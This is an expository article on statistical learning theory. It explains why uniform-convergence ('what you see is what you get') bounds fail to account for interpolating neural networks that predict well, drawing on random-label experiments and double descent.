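# Training risk and true risk in modern machine learning: why "what you see is what you get" bounds do not explain the gap

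## Training risk, true risk and the gap between them

Supervised machine learning fits a predictor to examples with known answers so that it can predict the answers for new examples. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when this works. Most of its classical guarantees show that a model's error rate on its training examples is close to its error rate on new ones, so a good fit is evidence of good predictions. Many modern models, including deep neural networks, fit their training examples perfectly, even the mislabelled ones, and still predict well. Their training error can be far below their error on new examples, and in those cases a proof that the two are close can't explain why the models predict well. Since the late 2010s, theorists have debated how much of the classical approach still applies to such models.

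### The basic terms

*Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) uses the standard example of a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Each photograph is a list x of pixel values, and its label y is −1 for a cat and 1 for a dog. A model, or classifier, is a function f that takes in x and returns one of the two labels. Training means choosing f based on a training set of n labelled photographs. In a neural network, f contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training changes them in small steps that reduce the errors on the training set.

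A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong a single prediction is. The simplest loss for classifiers is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is an error rate. The usual loss for predicting a quantity, such as a price, is the square loss (f(x) − y)².

The theory also needs some link between the training photographs and the ones that come later. The usual assumption is that every pair of photograph and label is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution P. This is a strong assumption, and it fails when, for example, a classifier trained on daylight photographs is used at night. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical study of the debate, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) compare it to assuming that nature is uniform, but they add that the present puzzle arises even when the assumption holds perfectly.

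Two averages of the loss now matter. The training risk (or empirical risk) is the average over the n training examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The true risk is the expected loss on a new draw from P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

With the 0-1 loss, the true risk is the probability that f mislabels the next photograph. Anyone with the training set can compute the training risk. Nobody can compute the true risk, because nobody knows P. The generalisation gap is the true risk minus the training risk. A classifier that mislabels 2% of its training photographs and would mislabel 7% of new ones has a gap of 0.05. (Some authors use the absolute value of the difference.)

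Some errors are unavoidable, because a blurred photograph could show either animal and people sometimes mislabel photographs. The Bayes risk is the lowest true risk that any predictor can have on P, and a model's excess risk is its true risk minus the Bayes risk.

Experimenters often add label errors on purpose, because they then know the Bayes risk. For each photograph, with probability q (the noise level), they replace the label with the result of a fair coin flip. The flip restores the original label half the time, so a fraction q/2 of the labels end up wrong. The noise is part of the distribution, so it affects the labels of new photographs too. If the original labels were beyond doubt and q is below 1, the best possible classifier still predicts the original label, which disagrees with the noisy label on a fraction q/2 of photographs. With q = 0.2, the Bayes risk is therefore 0.1.

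A model interpolates its training set when it fits every example exactly, including noisy ones, so its training risk is zero. The oldest common example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which has almost no parameters and gives a new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph. Each training photograph is its own nearest neighbour, so the rule reproduces every training label, right or wrong. A neural network can interpolate when it is overparameterised, meaning it has enough free parameters to fit any labelling of the training data. A common shorthand, which Nagarajan's thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adopts, is that there are more parameters than training examples. Many different settings of the weights then fit the training set equally well but disagree about new photographs.

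The term "generalization error" is used for three different quantities. Hsu (2020), in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, points out that researchers use it both for the error rate on new data and for the gap between training risk and true risk. *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph* (2026) measures it by the excess risk. A model can do well on one of these quantities and badly on another.

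### Small gap, low risk, and what the training data reveal

People who ask whether a model generalises may want to know whether its gap is small, whether its true risk is low, or whether they can determine either from the training data. The following classifiers show that these three questions can have different answers. Suppose that half the photographs show cats, that no photograph occurs twice, and that q = 0.2, so the Bayes risk is 0.1.

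| Classifier | Training risk | True risk | Gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin for every photograph | about 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0 | 0.4 |
| Lookup table: stored labels for training photographs, "cat" for all others | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Nearest neighbour, very large training set | 0 | about 0.18 | about 0.18 | about 0.08 |
| Weighted interpolating neighbours, very large training set | 0 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0 |

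A classifier that guesses by coin flip has almost no gap between training risk and true risk, but it is useless. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, the gap does not show how low either error is.

In a very large training set, a new photograph's nearest neighbour almost always shows the same animal. The nearest-neighbour rule is therefore wrong when exactly one of the two photographs has a noisy label, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

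The last row shows a rule that Hsu describes, from joint work with Belkin and Mitra. It averages the labels of several neighbours, with weights that grow without limit as the distance shrinks. The rule always has zero training risk, and under mild conditions on the distribution its true risk approaches the Bayes risk as the training set grows, so the gap does too. Here the gap settles at 0.1 however many photographs anyone collects, although no classifier could predict better. Anyone who judged the rule by its gap would reject it, but in Hsu's view the error on new data is what matters.

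The last three rows all have a training risk of zero, but their true risks range from 0.1 to 0.5, so training risk alone cannot distinguish them. Another statistic computed from the training data still might. *Learning by Compression* (2026) gives an extreme example, the convex hull of N points drawn at random from a circle. The hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, and the loss is 1 when a point falls outside it and 0 otherwise. Every training point lies inside the hull, so the training risk is always 0. A new point on the circle almost surely falls outside, so the true risk is always 1. Reconstructing the hull takes all N training points, so the number of points needed divided by N is also 1, equal to the true risk.

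### Why a held-out test set works

In practice, people estimate the true risk with a test set of labelled examples that they put aside before training and use only afterwards. The average loss on these examples is the test error. This works because f is fixed once training is over. Each of m fresh photographs then yields a loss of 0 or 1, independently of the others, with expected value R(f), so estimating R(f) is like estimating the bias of a coin from m tosses.

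Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far off the estimate can be:

P(|test error − R(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2mt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for t gives a margin of

t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 gives about 0.000184, and the square root of that is about 0.014. A test error of 7% on 10,000 fresh photographs therefore puts the true risk between about 5.6% and 8.4%, with 95% confidence. With 100 photographs, the margin would be about 0.14. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters or on how the model was trained, so it applies to a network with a trillion weights as well as to a straight line.

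The margin is a bit pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of losses. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) also gives Bernstein-type inequalities, which use the actual variance. For a classifier with a true risk of 2%, they reduce the one-sided 95% margin at m = 10,000 from about 0.012 to about 0.0035.

Test error only estimates true risk. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, object to the common habit of defining the gap as test error minus training error, because it hides the noise in the test set, repeated use of the same test data, and any shift in the distribution. Loog's survey *Supervised Classification* (2017) also observes that every example in the test set is one fewer to train on.

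### Why the same calculation fails on the training set

The formula does not give a valid bound on true risk when applied to the training set instead of the test set. With 50,000 training photographs and no training errors, the margin would be about 0.006, which would put the true risk below 1%. The calculation would give the same result for the lookup table in the second row above, whose true risk is 0.5.

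The mistake is to treat the losses as independent draws with mean R(f). This is correct for a function fixed before the photographs are drawn, but the training procedure chose the learned f because its losses on those photographs were low.

Nagarajan explains the error in terms of bad datasets. For a fixed f, most possible training sets give a training risk close to the true risk, and the misleading ones have total probability at most δ. But each f has its own misleading training sets, and Hoeffding's inequality does not specify which ones they are. Training picks f after the training set is drawn, so the inequality allows every training set to be misleading for the model trained on it, as happens with the lookup table.

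Selecting the model with the fewest training errors can make training risk misleadingly low even when none of the models has any skill. Suppose 10,000 classifiers label 100 photographs by coin flip. Each has a true risk of 0.5, and one picked before seeing the results would probably make between 40 and 60 errors. The best of the 10,000 will typically make about 31, for a training risk of 0.31. That is 0.19 below its true risk, well outside the margin of 0.14 that the formula allows for 100 examples, and the classifier appears skilled only because it was selected for its low error count.

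Reusing a test set can spoil it in the same way. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes generating many random classifiers, keeping those that beat chance on the test set, and taking their majority vote. The combined classifier can do well on that test set while its true risk is no better than 1/2. Reuse seems to do less harm in practice. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews the evidence that heavily reused benchmarks stay informative for longer than worst-case theory suggests. When researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, accuracy dropped, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over to the new ones. Reuse was probably not the main cause of the drop.

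A valid statement about the training set requires a stronger result than Hoeffding's inequality for one function. The classical approach is uniform convergence, which gives a guarantee for every model in a class at once, including whichever one training selects. But this guarantee includes a capacity term that grows with the flexibility of the class.

Nagarajan argues that such a guarantee is worth having even though test sets are easy to use and accurate, because a test set measures a model's success without explaining it. The held-out bound accounts for the model's performance on unseen data only by its performance on other unseen data. An explanation has to start from what was available during training.

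### The puzzle

Classical theory led people to expect that a good model's training risk and true risk would be close. A model with zero training risk on noisy data was considered overfitted, meaning that it had fitted accidental features of its training set, and textbooks warned that such models usually predict badly. The statistician Leo Breiman was already asking in 1995, before the deep learning boom, why heavily parameterised neural networks do not overfit. Since then, networks flexible enough to fit even randomly assigned labels have become routine, and with real labels they reach zero training risk and classify new images well. Belkin wrote in 2021 that in modern practice training risk and true risk were often dramatically different and "lacked any obvious connection". Test sets leave little doubt that these networks predict well, but it is still unclear what in the training data and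 training method would have justified expecting this.

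## What a "what you see is what you get" bound says

A "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) bound is an inequality of the form

true risk ≤ training risk + capacity term

which holds with high probability for the model that training selects. The usual way to get one is uniform convergence, which means proving the inequality for every model that training could have selected.

### A finite class of models

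Let H be a set of |H| models chosen before looking at the training set. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training risk of a single model in H on n examples differs from its true risk by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²).

The next step is the union bound, which Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) apply in their lecture notes for this purpose. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With one event per model, this gives

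P(some f in H has |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2|H|·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t completes the derivation. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) )

The inequality holds for every model in H at once, so it holds for the selected model, however that model was selected. For the 10,000 coin-flipping classifiers and 100 photographs above, it gives a margin of 0.25, which is larger than the best classifier's gap of 0.19.

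The margin grows slowly with the size of the class, because |H| enters only through its logarithm. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin for one model was about 0.006. For 1,000 models, ln(40,000) is about 10.6, and dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of about 0.01.

A neural network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. Dividing by 100,000 gives 222, and the square root is about 15. The bound then limits the true risk to the training risk plus 15, which is vacuous because an error rate never exceeds 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples. With 50,000 examples, a margin of 0.1 allows only about 45 such weights.

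The bound is tighter for models with no training errors. A fixed model with true risk above ε labels all n examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H that fits the training set perfectly has a true risk of at most ln(|H|/δ)/n. For 1,000 models this is about 0.0002 instead of 0.01. For the million-weight network it is about 440, so the tighter bound doesn't help there.

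In *Lecture 4*, Krishnamurthy (2017) finds it unsatisfying that both results need a finite class. Rounding the weights makes any class finite, but the bound then depends on the implementation. Storing the same weights in 64 bits would raise the margin from 15 to 21, although the network's predictions would hardly change.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

The union bound is also loose. Two networks that differ only in the last digit of one weight agree on nearly every photograph, so the training sets that are misleading about one are mostly misleading about the other, and the union bound counts those sets twice. Counting the different labellings a class can produce, rather than the networks in it, avoids much of this double counting.

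A simple classifier might look only at a photograph's brightness and predict "dog" above some threshold. There are infinitely many thresholds, but they can label 50,000 photographs, no two equally bright, in only 50,001 of the 2^50,000 conceivable ways.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for the brightness rule, which can label one photograph either way but can't call the darker of two photographs a dog and the brighter one a cat. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, it is 3. Lines can label the corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways, but they can't label any set of four points in all sixteen.

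A class with VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d labellings of n points when n is at least d, and this number grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, review how this leads to a gap of order √(d·ln(n/d)/n) for any distribution. For d = 3 and n = 50,000 that is about 0.02, ignoring constants. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that, conversely, a class has a uniform convergence guarantee that covers every distribution only if its capacity is finite.

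For networks built from piecewise linear units, the VC dimension grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers, so the bound is useful only with many more examples than weights. But the number of parameters isn't always a good guide to capacity. The rule "predict the sign of sin(wx)" has one parameter, w, and an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can produce any labelling of suitably placed points. Bartlett and colleagues build this rule into a small network by adding a ripple to its units, which raises the VC dimension from a small constant to infinity however slight the ripple is. They suggest that the VC dimension reflects fine details of a network that training may never exploit.

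Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match coin flips on the actual training photographs. Let ε₁, …, εₙ be independent coin flips with values −1 and 1. Then

Rad(H) = E[ max over f in H of (1/n)·(ε₁f(x₁) + … + εₙf(xₙ)) ]

where the expectation is over the flips. Suppose there are two photographs, one darker than the other. A single fixed classifier matches half the flips on average, so its complexity is 0. The brightness rule can match three of the four equally likely sequences perfectly, for a score of 1 each. On the fourth, "dog" for the darker photograph and "cat" for the brighter, it can match only one flip, for a score of 0. Its complexity is therefore 0.75. A class that can produce all four labellings has a complexity of 1.

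Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, quote the standard theorem that turns this number into a bound. For the 0-1 loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + Rad(H) + 3·√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.016. An overparameterised class can match any sequence of flips, so Rad(H) is 1 and the bound is vacuous. A better proof of uniform convergence over the whole class could not fix this, because Bartlett and colleagues also show that the expected largest deviation in a class is at least about half its Rademacher complexity, measured on the losses.

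### From the bound to a method of learning

Uniform convergence justifies empirical risk minimisation, which means picking the model in H with the lowest training risk. Call that model f̂, let f* be the model in H with the lowest true risk, and let ε be the margin. Then

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε ≤ R̂(f*) + ε ≤ R(f*) + 2ε

The middle step holds because f̂ has the lowest training risk in the class, and the other two follow from the bound. With 1,000 models and 50,000 examples, the true risk of f̂ is within about 0.02 of the lowest true risk in H.

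Even the best model in H may be poor, and the bound does not help us choose H. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions on the integers 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19. A learner sees f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The class of straight lines a₁x + a₀ has 361 members, and the one that fits is f(x) = x, which predicts 0 at x = 0. The class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ also has 361 members, and one of them fits just as well but predicts 9 at x = 0.

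The authors built the cubic class after looking at the data, but the derivation only applies to a class fixed in advance. Someone who had fixed the cubic class in advance would have the same guarantee as someone who had fixed the straight lines. A small class guarantees a small gap between training risk and true risk, but its training risk can still be high. If the truth is f(x) = x, for example, the cubic class fits most samples badly, and its high training risk shows that it was a poor choice.

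Vapnik's structural risk minimisation partly automates the choice of model class. It uses a sequence of increasingly rich classes, fixed in advance. With k classes, each class's bound is allowed to fail with probability at most δ/k, so all k bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The method then picks the model with the lowest sum of training risk and capacity term. The failure probability δ can also be divided unequally among the classes, which is the starting point for bounds based on prior preference.

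The table below shows this for four classes whose models take 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 bits to store, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. The training risks are made up.

| Bits per model | Training risk | Capacity term | Bound on true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Structural risk minimisation picks the 1,000-bit model, although a larger one fits the training data perfectly. Bartlett and colleagues prove that this works nearly as well as knowing the right class in advance. For every class, the selected model's true risk is at most the best true risk in that class plus twice the class's capacity term. In practice, few people compute the sum of training risk and capacity term that the method minimises. Standard methods such as support vector machines and the Lasso follow the same idea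 by penalising large weights.

The bound in the last column falls and then rises in a U shape. The table doesn't show that the true risk follows the same curve. The 10,000-bit model has a true risk of at most 0.26, but it could be 0.05, lower than that of any other model in the table. Classical textbooks usually draw the U for the true risk, because small classes underfit by missing real patterns and large ones overfit. In *CS229 Lecture notes*, Ng gives the example of a fifth-degree polynomial that predicts house prices from living area. It fits the prices in the training set very well, but nobody expects it to do well on other houses.

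### What the capacity term may depend on

Finite-class and VC bounds assign one number to a class, whatever the training data. Rademacher complexity depends on the actual photographs, and margin bounds also depend on how decisively a model classifies them.

Researchers introduced margin bounds in the 1990s to explain boosting, a method that trains many weak classifiers and combines them by a weighted vote. Adding classifiers makes the combined class richer, so a capacity bound gets worse. But experimenters found that accuracy on new data could keep improving even after the vote made no training errors. The margin of an example is the vote for its correct label minus the vote against it. Belkin describes the idea behind margin bounds as ignoring the models that nobody would select. Most functions in a typical class predict no better than chance, so it doesn't matter whether their training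 risk is close to their true risk. A capacity term that covers only the models that fit the training data well can be much smaller. He adds that margin theory was never universally accepted as an explanation of boosting.

In *Generalization in Deep Learning*, Bartlett and Rakhlin (2019) use a margin to bound the true risk of the perceptron, an early single-layer network that changes its weights only after a mistake. If all examples lie within distance D of the origin, and some plane through the origin has every example on its correct side and at least γ away, the perceptron makes at most D²/γ² mistakes, however often it cycles through the data. An example that never causes a mistake doesn't affect the final weights, so the perceptron would have classified it correctly without training on it. If each of n + 1 examples is left out in turn, at most D²/γ² of them can be misclassified, so the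 expected true risk after training on n examples is at most D²/γ² divided by n + 1.

With D = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 50,000, this is about 0.002. The number of weights doesn't appear in the calculation and could even be infinite. Bartlett and Rakhlin conclude that a model with more parameters than data can still predict well, but they call the margin a strong assumption, stronger than the absence of noise.

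Other bounds measure capacity by the size of the learned weights. Bartlett and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of one kind of two-layer network with d inputs by B·√(2·ln(2d)/n). Here B limits the total size of the weights into each hidden unit, and the weights out of the hidden units have a total size of at most 1. For 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each and B = 1, the bound is about 0.019, regardless of the number of hidden units.

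For deeper networks, theorists use the spectral norm of each layer, which is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The product of these norms limits how much the network can amplify a small change in its input. One bound multiplies this product by a measure of how far the weights are from fixed reference matrices, then divides by √n. Ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 each give a product of 1,024, while √n is only about 224 for 50,000 training examples. The bound is then vacuous unless the weights stay close to the reference matrices, so its usefulness depends on the norms that training produces.

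The learned weights aren't fixed in advance, so the proofs bound the gap over all networks whose norm is below some limit. To get a bound that depends on the trained network's own norm, theorists combine the bounds for a series of limits, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, much as in structural risk minimisation. Leroux and colleagues survey a newer approach, which bounds the gap only over the models that training passes through. This usually requires an extra term for how strongly that set of models depends on the training data.

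Belkin counts all the capacity bounds here as WYSIWYG, including those that depend on the data. In each case, the training risk approximates the true risk, and the capacity term limits the difference. An interpolating model has zero training risk, so a bound that limits its true risk to 0.1 does so by limiting the gap to 0.1. An objection based on the size of the gap therefore applies to every bound of this form, whatever its capacity term contains.

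Some bounds are hard to classify. Belkin concedes that one could "cheat" by letting the capacity term depend on complicated manipulations of the data, such as cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training set as a test set. The result might have the right form, but he questions whether it would be a useful generalisation bound.

### One-sided, correct, tight and non-vacuous bounds

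A two-sided bound limits the absolute difference between training risk and true risk. A one-sided bound limits only how far the true risk can exceed the training risk. For a single model, the two bounds have similar margins. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the lecture notes *Some Statistical Learning Theory* give a margin of 0.12 for the one-sided bound and 0.14 for the two-sided bound.

For a whole class, the one-sided and two-sided bounds can differ as much as possible. Suppose that all labels are correct and no photograph occurs twice. Let H contain every classifier that is right about all photographs except those on some finite list. Each of these classifiers has a true risk of 0, so the one-sided bound holds with a margin of 0. But for any training set, H contains a classifier that gets every training photograph wrong. Its training risk is 1, so the two-sided bound fails for every margin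 below 1. A one-sided bound is enough to guarantee good predictions. It is also enough for empirical risk minimisation, because the last step of the argument above uses only Hoeffding's inequality for the fixed model f*.

A bound is correct if it holds with the stated probability, tight if it is close to the actual value, and non-vacuous if it improves on what was known without data. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has a true risk of 0.07. Bounds of 15, 0.45 and 0.08 are all correct, but 15 is vacuous, 0.45 beats chance but is loose, and only 0.08 is tight. A bound of 0.51 on a coin-flipping classifier is tight but vacuous. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a uniform convergence bound may be valid but numerically loose for interpolating models. Many formulas in this field leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so we can't use them to determine whether a bound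 is vacuous for a particular network.

### Origin of the phrase

The phrase goes back at least to *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* by Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018). They wrote that nearly all theoretical analyses of generalisation required a "what you see is what you get" setup, in which performance on new data is close to performance on the training data. They criticised stability bounds as well as capacity bounds. Stability bounds limit the gap by showing that small changes in the training data hardly affect the learned model. In his 2021 article, Belkin shortened the phrase to WYSIWYG and applied it to the bounds themselves.

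In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) use the phrase (WYSIWYG for short) for a property of training procedures, also called distributional generalization. A procedure has this property if every bounded measurement of the model's behaviour, not just the loss, has nearly the same average on training data as on new data. These measurements include the error rate on a minority subgroup. Kulynych and colleagues prove that differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example, guarantees this property. They treat WYSIWYG as a design goal that standard training often misses, whereas Belkin uses the term for a form of explanation that he considers inadequate for modern models.

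### When the class is too rich

These theorems have the form "if the capacity is small compared with the amount of data, the gap is small". When the capacity is large, the condition fails and the theorem gives no information about the gap, so none of these theorems implies that a rich class must predict badly. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that good predictions from an interpolating network therefore don't contradict the classical theory. These predictions do challenge the habit of explaining good predictions by low capacity.

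There are also negative theorems, but they concern the worst case. Bartlett and Rakhlin cite a "no free lunch" theorem: for any learning algorithm and any number of examples, there is a distribution on which perfect prediction is possible but the algorithm's expected true risk is close to 1/2. So no useful guarantee can cover every distribution without further assumptions. A given algorithm may still do much better on the distribution of real photographs. For example, a capacity bound for the nearest-neighbour rule is vacuous because the rule fits any labels. Yet theorists have proved, without bounding the gap, that its true risk with enough data is at most about twice the Bayes risk.

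## How training risk and true risk diverge in practice

A WYSIWYG bound can explain good predictions only if its capacity term is small whenever the true risk is low. Experiments with neural networks show that this is hard to achieve, because the gap between training risk and true risk can go from small to large while the network, the training method and the training risk stay the same.

### Equal training risk, unequal true risk

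The best-known experiment comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). They trained several networks twice on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, once with the real labels and once with random labels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so no classifier can do better on new images than guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time.

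Two of the networks, small versions of Inception and AlexNet with about 1.6 and 1.4 million parameters, scanned images with small filters. In the other two, every unit fed into every unit of the next layer.

| Network | Training error, real labels | Test error, real labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
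| Small AlexNet | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 0% | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

The Inception network had zero training risk on both real and random labels, but its true risk was about 0.14 with real labels and 0.90 with random ones. Even when trained only on real labels, four networks had the same training risk but very different true risks.

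Zhang and colleagues found that training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels, with the same learning rate schedule. They had expected it to fail or slow down a lot. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network fitted 95% of the random labels, with a test accuracy of 0.11%. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the training error still reached zero, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

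They also switched off the explicit regularisers, which are the usual methods for discouraging overfitting. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, data augmentation trains on randomly cropped or altered images, and dropout disables randomly chosen units during training. On CIFAR-10, the Inception network had a test error of 11.0% with random crops and weight decay, and 14.3% without them. On ImageNet, the test error rose from 22% to 40% with all regularisers off, while random guessing would give 99.9%. Regularisation helps, but these networks can predict much better than chance without it.

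Regularisation didn't reliably prevent memorisation either. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels. The exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

Even if training reaches only a small part of the class of all possible networks, measuring the capacity of that part alone is not enough to give a useful bound, because the same training method also reached networks that matched random labels. A capacity term that depends on the architecture, the training method and the images, but not on the labels, has the same value in both Inception runs. With random labels, the training risk is 0 and the true risk is 0.9, so a correct bound needs a capacity term of at least 0.9. With real labels, the same bound on the true risk is therefore also at least 0.9, although the true risk is only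 0.14.

The networks that training can reach match random labels almost perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is close to 1. A single random labelling is good evidence for this because, with two classes, changing one of n labels changes the best possible match by at most 2/n. For 50,000 images, the result typically varies by less than 0.005 from one random labelling to the next. Zhang and colleagues used ten classes, but they expect the same for two. They raise a similar objection to the usual stability bounds, which depend on the training algorithm but not on the label distribution.

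"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct examples with d inputs each. Its experiments use CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values each, so about 102,000 weights are enough for the 50,000 training images. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiments ordinary training found such weights in larger networks.

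The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the real labels. A network trained on real labels may have larger margins than one trained on random labels, and its weights may be smaller, closer to their starting values or easier to compress. A bound could use any of these properties, or it could cover only the networks that training produces from real data.

Zhang and colleagues warn about using the size of the weights. They fitted a kernel machine, a linear model on a very large set of fixed features, to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the norm of the weights from about 220 to 390. The two norms refer to different features, so this result is stronger evidence against comparing raw norms than against norm-based bounds in general.

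### True risk that keeps falling after training risk reaches zero

An earlier paper, *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014), varied the width of networks with one hidden layer. The networks were trained without regularisation on 50,000 MNIST images, reduced to 100 pixels each. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to reach zero training error. Test error kept falling as width increased beyond that, even when the networks had more parameters than there were training examples.

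The 32-unit network has only 3,520 weights, far fewer than the 50,000 training images. It interpolates the real labels without being overparameterised.

Test error can fall as a network gets wider even when the extra width does not help it represent the true pattern more accurately. To show this, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units and changed every MNIST label to match its predictions. Any network with at least four units could then represent the labels perfectly. When they trained networks on 2,000 of these images, test error still fell as width increased, both with these labels and after they randomly changed 5% of them. They suggested that training favours networks that are simple in some sense, perhaps with small weights, and that wider networks allow simpler solutions.

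Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the classical U-shaped curve to models large enough to fit the training set exactly. As a model grows, its test risk first falls, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit the training set. Beyond the threshold, the test risk falls again, often below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent.

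Belkin and colleagues' clearest example is a linear model on N randomly generated features, trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. With more features than digits, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and they chose the one with the smallest norm. The test risk peaked at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. At that point the model has just enough features to fit the data, so it has to rely on features barely present in the images, and its weights are very large. Additional features let it fit the same data with smaller weights. Belkin and colleagues also mention that kernel machines, like neural networks, can predict nearly optimally after interpolating very noisy labels.

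For a network with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 digits, test risk peaked at about 40,000 parameters (roughly 50 hidden units), which is the number of examples times the number of classes. Neyshabur and colleagues reached zero training error with far fewer weights per example, probably partly because Belkin and colleagues used the square loss. Reaching zero square loss requires matching ten numbers per image, while zero classification error only requires the correct label to have the highest score.

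In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues extended the search for double descent to deeper networks. They trained ResNet18 networks, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels changed to wrong ones. They scaled the width up to the standard value of 64 and trained for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The test error peaked at about the width where the training error reached zero, then fell. More label noise, data augmentation or training data moved the peak to larger networks, because each makes the training set harder to fit. Label noise also made the peak higher, but a peak appeared without added noise on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

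Test error can follow the same curve as training time increases. With 20% of the labels wrong, the test error of large ResNets fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again. Some of these networks ended with a lower test error than at the first minimum. For a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data, the test error fell and then rose, so stopping early gave a lower test error.

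Nakkiran and colleagues connect the two effects by defining effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error. It grows with both network size and training time. They conjecture that the test error behaves unusually when this number is close to n. Adding data can therefore raise the test error by bringing n closer to that number. In their experiments, transformers of some sizes translated German to English worse after training on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000.

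*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reproduced the double descent in training time on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, but only for networks above a certain width. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found a peak for a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 without added noise, where Nakkiran and colleagues mostly saw a plateau, and suggests that errors in the original labels may be the cause. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reran the experiment on MNIST and found only the second descent. Ten or fewer hidden units were enough to interpolate training sets of 100 to 60,000 digits, and the test error fell steadily from there.

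The peak may matter little in practice. Nakkiran and colleagues noted that it often disappears when training stops at the best moment, although they found an exception on CIFAR-100. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) that ordinary regularisation may be why double descent generally doesn't show up in studies of how language models improve with size. The case against WYSIWYG bounds depends instead on the region beyond the threshold, where the training risk stays at zero while the true risk still changes.

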